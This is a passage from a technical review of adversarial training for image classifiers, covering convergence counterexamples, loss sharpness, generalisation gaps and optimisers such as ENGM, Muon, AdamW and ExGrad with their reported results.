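The construction uses a single training example with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones. The tiny features are smaller than the perturbation budget, so the attack can reverse them. The best robust classifier therefore ignores them, but a classifier trained by gradient descent does not.

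A smaller version shows the mechanism. The input has one feature equal to 2 and 10,000 features equal to 0.01, the label is +1, the attack budget is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. All weights start at zero, where the attack has no effect, so the first step gives every small weight a value of 0.005. Because these weights are now positive, the attack lowers each small feature from 0.01 to −0.49, and the next step moves each small weight down by almost 0.49, to −0.485. The attack then raises the small features to 0.51, and the step after that pushes the weights back above zero.

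| Step | Large weight | Each small weight | Margin from the large weight | Margin from the small weights | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.5 | −24.5 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.485 | 3.75 | −2,473.5 | 2,469.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.025 | 6 | −122.5 | 116.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.465 | 8.25 | −2,371.5 | 2,363.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.045 | 10.5 | −220.5 | 210.0 |

The large weight adds only 2.25 to the robust margin per step. The small weights overshoot zero each time, and their combined effect is far larger because there are so many of them. The loss stays above 20 until step 50, when the small weights happen to land very close to zero and the loss drops to almost nothing. Standard training on the same example lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.08 in one step and continues to lower it at every step after that.

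A lower learning rate makes the small weights overshoot less, but it also slows the growth of the large weight. Feng and Paudice choose the number of small features so that, at any learning rate, one of these problems keeps the loss from getting close to zero within T steps.

The theorem describes a worst case that is far from ordinary data. With a budget of 0.5, it applies only for T above 128, and the example then needs more than four billion features. The constant, ln(1 + ε/192), is also small, at 0.0026 for this budget. Although the rises continue forever, they may not be visible in practice. In the small example, the residual at step 50 is below 10⁻³⁷, so the weights almost stop moving and the next rise is extremely far away. The result rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but it does not imply that training on a typical dataset will be slow.

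### Evidence for sharper minima

Jumps in the gradient are an extreme case of curvature, and researchers disagree about how adversarial training affects curvature in general. The usual measure of curvature is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The eigenvalues grew consistently with the budget. The researchers also divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at random weights to correct for differences in the scale of the loss. On CIFAR-10, this average was about 2.30 at every budget, so the correction hardly changes the comparison.

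They also looked for low-loss paths between pairs of separately trained networks. In standard training and at small budgets, they easily found a curve through weight space along which the loss stayed low, but at larger budgets the loss rose along the curves they found.

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, offer a proof for L2 attacks. For one example with worst-case input x' and residual s, the Hessian of the robust loss is

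s(1 − s) x'x'ᵀ + s(ε/‖w‖₂)(I − ŵŵᵀ), where ŵ = w/‖w‖₂

The first term is the Hessian with the perturbed input held fixed. The second appears because the perturbation changes direction when the weights do, and it adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to w. The proof assumes that each example's gradient is zero at the best weights. The first term then vanishes, s is one half, and the largest eigenvalue is ε/(2‖w‖₂), which is proportional to the budget ε for weights of a given length.

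That assumption is very restrictive. An example's gradient is zero at finite weights only if yx = εŵ, so yx would have to be the same vector, of length ε, for every example. A given dataset can satisfy this for at most one budget, so we cannot use the theorem to compare two budgets on the same data.

The experiments are better evidence. When Yamada and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the three largest eigenvalues grew almost linearly with the budget, for both L2 and L-infinity attacks. Training on random noise of the same size had much less effect. Plots of the loss around ResNet-18 networks also became steeper with larger budgets.

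### Evidence for falling sharpness

Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness throughout training instead of comparing finished networks. For a quadratic loss hθ²/2, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, so θ moves further from the minimum at every step if the curvature h exceeds 2/η. In standard training with full-batch gradient descent, a neural network's sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.005, the threshold 2/η is 400.

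In adversarial training, the sharpness also rose at first, but then it began to oscillate and drifted down, ending well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this in four kinds of network, with L2 and L-infinity attacks, and with both FGSM and PGD. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations, the sharpness behaved as in standard training, so changing the inputs at every step does not alone cause the downward drift.

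They explain a possible cause with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts b(a + z) from an input z. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. Near a minimum, the standard loss is (ab)²/2, so every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a minimum. At a = 0, the sharpness is b². With suitable starting weights, gradient descent settles where b² is just below 2/η.

An attacker who can change z by up to ε can raise the size of the output to (|a| + ε)|b|. Under this attack, only b = 0 gives zero loss, so training has to remove b, the weight that made the loss sharp. Feng and Paudice prove that, for small learning rates and as long as training avoids the kinks, the final sharpness is of order η + ε². In this model, b also makes the output sensitive to the input. It is unclear whether the same mechanism operates in deep networks.

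### Do these results conflict?

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect sharpness.

| | Liu and colleagues | Yamada and colleagues (theorem) | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 and a small convolutional network | Logistic regression | Four small networks |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10, Adam on MNIST | None | Full-batch gradient descent |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Logistic | Squared error |
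| Perturbation in the Hessian | Fixed | Moves with the weights | Fixed |
| Stage of training | End | Best weights | Throughout |
| Finding | Sharper with larger budgets | Sharper with larger budgets | Rises, then falls below 2/η |

The choice of loss probably matters most. With two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 0.001 when the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.1%, and 0.21 when it gives the wrong class 30%. A standard network that fits its training data confidently therefore has a nearly flat loss, even if its scores respond strongly to the weights, while an adversarially trained network with larger residuals does not. Larger residuals at larger perturbation budgets could produce Liu and colleagues' ranking on their own.

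Squared error has the same curvature with respect to the output no matter how well the network fits the data. A standard network can therefore stay at the edge of stability even after its error becomes small, which makes it possible to see that adversarial training has lower sharpness.

The learning rate also differs. Feng and Paudice kept it constant, whereas Liu and colleagues cut it from 0.1 to 0.001 on CIFAR-10. This raises the sharpness limit of 2/η from 20 to 2,000, although momentum and mini-batch noise change the exact limit. Sharpness that fell in the first part of training could rise again after the cut. Feng and Paudice also used only 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes and L-infinity budgets of at most 4/255, half the usual value.

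The theorem of Yamada and colleagues uses a different definition of sharpness from the other two studies. If the perturbed inputs stay fixed as the weights change, the loss on those inputs never exceeds the robust loss, and the two are equal at the current weights. Where both are smooth, the robust loss must therefore curve upwards at least as strongly in every direction as the loss with fixed inputs. For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and an L2 budget of 0.3, the sharpness is 0.186 in standard training. In adversarial training, it is 0.198 with the perturbation fixed and 0.234 when the perturbation changes with the weights. Measurements with fixed perturbations can therefore miss some of the robust loss's curvature, and they miss every jump in its gradient.

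These findings are compatible. Networks trained with cross-entropy can end up sharper at larger budgets, while those trained with squared error and a constant learning rate drift to flatter regions. Neither result justifies a general claim that adversarial training finds sharper or flatter minima. Measuring how much the loss and the learning-rate schedule each matter would require tracking the sharpness of the same network under both losses, with and without learning-rate cuts.

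### Stability and the generalisation gap

Jumps in the gradient also weaken a standard argument for why SGD generalises. Suppose we train two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one example. If the copies end up with nearly the same weights, training is stable, and the expected gap between training and test loss is small.

When two copies of a model are trained on datasets that differ in one example, a step on the same example never moves them further apart if the loss is smooth and convex and the learning rate is small enough. They move apart only when SGD draws the example that differs, which happens less often in a larger dataset.

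A kink removes this protection. With the robust loss |θ| and a learning rate of η = 0.1, copies at 0.01 and −0.01 step to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. For a convex loss whose gradient can jump by at most J, such steps can move the copies up to about ηJ√T apart after T steps. This limit does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the stability argument no longer guarantees a small generalization gap, though it does not prove that the gap is large.

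The measured gap between training and test accuracy grows with the budget in deep networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yamada and colleagues report a gap of 5.1 percentage points in standard training, 12.8 at a budget of 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255. On photographs of house numbers, it rises from 3.9 points in standard training to 31.3 at 16/255. They attribute the gap to sharpness, but they attacked each network with its own budget, so the task also became harder as the budget grew.

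Yamada and colleagues' logistic regression results suggest the opposite. The loss became sharper as the budget grew, yet at the largest L-infinity budget the model classified 96.6% of attacked test images correctly and 95.4% of attacked training images. They count the absolute difference between the two accuracies as a growing generalisation gap, but a model that does better on test data than on training data has not overfitted.

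## Optimisers and schedules adapted to these gradients

If large and uneven gradients hold adversarial training back, an optimiser that limits them should produce more robust networks. Several methods limit these gradients and so help test this idea. But most of them change more than the gradient's size, so a gain in robustness alone does not confirm the explanation.

### Capping each example's gradient

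After measuring gradient norms in both kinds of training, Dabouei and colleagues designed an optimiser called ENGM (example-normalised gradient descent with momentum). Ordinary momentum SGD adds each mini-batch gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones and moves the weights against that sum. ENGM first multiplies each example's gradient gᵢ by

wᵢ = min(α / ‖gᵢ‖, 1)

and only then takes the average. A gradient longer than the cap α keeps its direction but shrinks to length α, and a shorter one stays as it is. With α = 5, a gradient of norm 20 gets a weight of 0.25 and one of norm 2 gets a weight of 1.

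They prove that the capped gradients have a variance of at most 4α². A tighter bound of α² also holds, because the variance can't exceed the mean squared norm, which the cap limits to α². At α = 5, the best value for their ResNet-18, the tighter bound is 25, compared with the variance of 185 they measured in ordinary adversarial training at 8/255.

Capping each example's gradient lowers the variance, but it also changes the solution by making outliers count for less. Suppose a model has one weight θ and three examples with losses (θ − a)²/2, where a is 0, 0 and 9. Gradient descent on the average loss goes to the mean, θ = 3. With a cap of 1, the gradients balance at θ = 0.5, where they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If we change the 9 to 9,000, the mean moves to 3,000 but the capped solution stays at 0.5. Dabouei and colleagues also state that ENGM converges at a rate that depends on α and not on the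 variance, but the example shows that this can't mean convergence to a minimum of the original loss.

Finding every norm exactly takes a separate backward pass for each example. Two approximations avoid most of this work by using the correlation between parameter-gradient and input-gradient norms, since a single backward pass gives the input gradients for a whole batch. A-ENGM estimates each parameter-gradient norm as

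‖gᵢ‖ ≈ γ₁ ‖∇x Lᵢ‖ + γ₀

and refits γ₁ and γ₀ at regular intervals (for example, every 50 mini-batches) by computing the true norms for one batch. N-ENGM drops γ₀ and absorbs γ₁ into α, so it never needs the true norms. Both then multiply each example's loss by its estimated weight and leave the rest to momentum SGD. The average error in the weights stayed below 10%.

The paper's formula for these approximate weights has a maximum in place of the minimum, which is almost certainly a misprint. With a maximum and α = 5, a gradient of norm 20 would keep its full length, and one of norm 1 would grow to norm 5.

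### What the comparison with SGD shows

Dabouei and colleagues compared ENGM with three other ways of controlling the gradient. Batch clipping shortens the mini-batch gradient if its norm exceeds a threshold, which they set to 25. SNGM (stochastic normalised gradient descent with momentum) always divides the mini-batch gradient by its norm. F-ENGM gives every example's gradient the same length, so it lengthens the short ones. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

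| Optimiser | Clean | PGD, best checkpoint | PGD, last checkpoint | AutoAttack | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 84.7% | 50.9% | 44.2% | 46.8% | 0.60 |
| Batch clipping | 84.0% | 51.9% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 0.61 |
| SNGM | 83.7% | 52.0% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 0.63 |
| F-ENGM | 82.9% | 50.1% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 5.05 |
| N-ENGM | 84.4% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 48.1% | 0.75 |
| A-ENGM | 83.6% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 0.83 |
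| ENGM | 83.4% | 53.0% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 5.06 |

ENGM gains 2.5 points over SGD under AutoAttack, so the improvement also holds against an attack stronger than PGD. N-ENGM keeps about half of this gain and takes only 25% longer than SGD. ENGM also seems to reduce robust overfitting, but the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. The paper lists a relative drop of 3.9% from the best checkpoint to the last, which would put the last at 51.0%, not the reported 52.8%.

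F-ENGM also bounds the variance, yet it does no better than SGD, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that variance is the main problem. F-ENGM lengthens the short gradients of images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, until they affect the update as much as those of misclassified images. The gain from ENGM seems to depend on shortening the longest gradients without lengthening the short ones.

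Some of the gain from capping the gradient norm could come from shorter steps, because Dabouei and colleagues kept SGD at its usual learning rate of 0.1. The mean gradient norm in ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 was about 10, so a cap of 5 shortens many gradients considerably and lowers the effective learning rate. They found that very small caps reduce both clean and robust accuracy, much as a very low learning rate would.

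ENGM might also work as a regulariser. It slightly lowers clean accuracy and helps most at the last checkpoint, as we would expect if the cap limits how closely the network fits its hardest images. It is also less sensitive than SGD to the strength of weight decay. Dabouei and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay normally makes SGD less affected by examples with very large gradients.

ENGM's advantage over SGD grew with the perturbation budget, and SGD was slightly better when the budget was zero. Across several datasets and training methods, ENGM improved accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 2.2 points for L-infinity training and 1.2 points for L2 training, where the usual perturbations are shorter. This fits the gradient explanation, though robust overfitting also tends to worsen as the budget grows.

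Capping can also help in standard training. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-100 images. Capping each example's gradient raised test accuracy from 58.0% to 64.6%, while clipping the batch gradient raised it only to 58.8%. They suggest that a few outliers with very large gradients had been slowing training. Training accuracy also rose, from 81% to 89%, so the cap improved optimisation rather than only reducing overfitting. Gains from capping are therefore not evidence of a problem specific to adversarial gradients.

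Nobile and Grohs used a faster way to compute the individual norms, and training took only about 1.3 times as long as with batch clipping. This might not carry over to a ResNet, because BatchNorm makes each image's loss depend on the rest of the batch. They also found per-example clipping too slow to be worthwhile for the language model GPT-2.

### Vision transformers need clipping more than convolutional networks do

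Vision transformers split an image into patches and relate them through attention, the mechanism used in language models. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained three vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Without gradient clipping, the gradient norm exploded at the start of training, and two of the models, ViT-B and DeiT-S, ended with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. With the mini-batch gradient clipped to a norm of 1, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The third model, Swin-B, gained only 0.4 points from clipping, and convolutional networks were almost unaffected.

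For ViT-B and DeiT-S, the size of the updates was clearly the problem, since reduced overfitting could not have raised robust accuracy from chance to 48%. But a learning rate lower than the 0.1 Mo and colleagues started with might also have prevented the failure. Training did not collapse when Yan and colleagues trained ViT-B using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and an algorithm with no clipping step. The network reached only 31.0% robust accuracy, though their recipe differed in other ways too.

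The findings of exploding gradients in these transformers and small early gradients in the section on gradient size can both be correct, because the transformers were pretrained, whereas the small gradients came from ResNets with random initial weights.

### Raising the budget gradually

A cap on the gradient cannot help when the gradient is already too small. Liu and colleagues address the small early gradients by changing the attack. In their linear schedule, the budget in epoch d of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

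ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

with any value below zero raised to zero and any value above the target lowered to the target. If ε_min is 0, ε_max is 12/255 and the target is 8/255, the budget reaches its target two thirds of the way through the warm-up and then stays there. Training begins as standard training, so the network can learn to tell the classes apart before the attack becomes strong.

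On CIFAR-10, the linear schedule lowered a ResNet-18's robust error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. It also lowered the error by 1.6 points under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and by 0.9 points under Square, an attack that uses no gradients. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from input gradients that mislead the attack. For a VGG network, the schedule reduced the clean error from 28.3% to 23.6% but hardly changed the PGD error.

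Liu and colleagues also restarted the learning rate and the budget twice during training and combined the predictions of the three resulting models. This reduced the ResNet-18's PGD error much more, but mostly because of the restarts and combined predictions, which gave an error of 49.0% even with a constant budget. The linear schedule lowered it by only another 0.4 points.

Warming up the learning rate did not bring similar benefits, which suggests that shorter early steps are not enough to produce them. But a budget schedule also leaves fewer epochs at the full budget, and the ResNet-18 results without restarts come from the final model after 200 epochs, so some of the gain could come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

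Budget warm-up can matter far more when fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that a fixed budget delays learning. With the budget fixed at 4/255, validation accuracy first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

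One schedule keeps the perturbation budget at zero for the first epochs and then raises it linearly. For a Swin transformer on the aircraft data, where training with a fixed budget failed, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. On dog breeds, where a fixed budget worked fairly well, clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7% but robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

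In earlier work on training from scratch, the benefit of warm-up also depended on the architecture. Ngnawé and colleagues cite work that found limited gains from warm-up in ResNets. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that warm-up improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers.

### Muon, AdamW and SGD

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, takes steps whose size does not depend on the scale of the gradient. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running sum M of gradients, as momentum SGD does. The singular values of M describe how strongly M acts in different directions, and Muon sets all the nonzero ones to 1. For example, if M is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1, a momentum SGD step is 30 times as long in the first direction as in the second. Muon replaces M with the identity matrix, so its step is equally long in both.

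AdamW also removes most of the gradient's overall scale, but it does so separately for each weight, dividing the weight's momentum by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. If the scale of adversarial gradients were the main obstacle, both Muon and AdamW should do better than SGD.

Yan and colleagues compared the three on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoPGD after L-infinity training at 8/255, first at the best checkpoint and then at the last.

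| Network | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% / 41.7% | 43.9% / 43.7% | 39.6% / 38.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% / 37.2% | 46.7% / 43.8% | 42.5% / 41.4% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% / 39.2% | 46.6% / 46.8% | 42.6% / 40.9% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% / 26.2% | 30.4% / 19.9% | 12.1% / 12.9% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% / 25.6% | 31.8% / 23.0% | 12.9% / 6.1% |

At the best checkpoint, Muon beats SGD on the two wide convolutional networks but loses to it on the other three models. AdamW is worst on every model except WideResNet-34-20, where it beats SGD. Removing the gradient's scale is evidently not enough to improve training.

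SGD's results on the wide networks look weak, since its robust accuracy fell as the convolutional networks grew. Yan and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 1.0 for these networks, ten times the usual value. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-34-10 using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and reached 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above any result in the table. Muon may therefore have beaten a poorly tuned SGD.

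The AutoAttack results do not resolve this question either. For WideResNet-34-10, Yan and colleagues report the same accuracy under AutoAttack as under AutoPGD, to a hundredth of a percentage point, for all three optimisers. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks, so it would normally find at least a few more errors than AutoPGD alone.

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against both L-infinity and L1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. The best checkpoints reached 22.2% accuracy under L-infinity attack with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. SGD used a learning rate of 1.0, and the other two used 0.0001. They say Muon needs more tuning at this scale before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

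They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss before computing the gradient for the update. On WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy with SAM was 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the last, so there was no robust overfitting. SAM does not cap or equalise the gradients of individual examples, so a smaller drop between checkpoints, like the one with ENGM, is weak evidence that large gradients caused the overfitting.

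### Why rescaling each weight separately may do worse

Apart from weight decay, AdamW's first step moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If a weight matrix has a gradient with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01), AdamW moves all four weights equally, although the largest gradient entry is a hundred times the smallest. If the small entries are mostly noise, much of the step is noise too. The largest singular value of this step is 2, and for an n × n matrix it can be as large as n, whereas Muon's is always 1.

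Repeated steps of this kind could make the weight matrices act much more strongly in some directions than in others. Yan and colleagues measured this with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. In PreActResNet-18, the average over layers stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but grew to about 50 within 30 epochs with AdamW. Lower condition numbers went with higher robust accuracy, but this is only a correlation across three optimisers.

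They prove that Muon keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix below a bound, which is at least 2,000 at the weight decay they used. The measured values were between about 1 and 55 for all three optimisers, so the bound cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

How much AdamW trails SGD also depends on the training recipe. With pretraining and gradient clipping, Mo and colleagues' ViT-B reached 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with AdamW and 49.1% with SGD. Their Swin-B collapsed to 10% with AdamW and a learning rate that fell in steps, but reached 45.2% with a cyclic schedule. AdamW's rescaling of each weight's update therefore does not make the near-collapse seen in Yan and colleagues' transformers inevitable.

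### Separating the gradient's length from its direction

None of these comparisons changes only the gradient's length. ExGrad, the method proposed by Ye and colleagues, comes with a control that does. For each mini-batch, it computes three gradients:

- the gradient on the clean images
- the gradient on the attacked images
- the gradient on the attacked images after a small change to the weights that raises the robust loss, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)

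ExGrad takes a small trial step with each gradient, measures how the margins of the attacked images change, and restores the weights. It then solves for the mixture of gradients that should improve the margins most. The three coefficients must add up to 1 but can be negative, and a radius R limits how far they can move from 1/3 each.

At R = 1, ExGrad's average coefficients at the best checkpoints were −0.33 for the clean gradient, 0.60 for the adversarial gradient and 0.73 for the AWP gradient. To first order, the adversarial gradient is the clean gradient g plus an extra term e. If we treat the AWP gradient as a second copy of the adversarial gradient, the mixture is −0.33g + 1.33(g + e), or g + 1.33e. ExGrad then acts like adversarial training with e increased by a third, which may be why clean accuracy falls as R grows.

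As a control, Ye and colleagues rescaled each mixture to the length of the AWP gradient without changing the mixture's direction. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-4, this changed accuracy under PGD by at most 0.4 points. With the lengths matched, raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 still increased PGD accuracy from 56.6% to 58.9%, so most of that increase must come from the direction of the update.

The benefit of the larger radius does not hold under AutoAttack. Without length matching, ExGrad at R = 1.2 beat AWP by 2.8 points under PGD but was 1.1 points worse under AutoAttack. At R = 0.8, its AutoAttack accuracy was higher than AWP's by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-10 difference is within the variation between runs.
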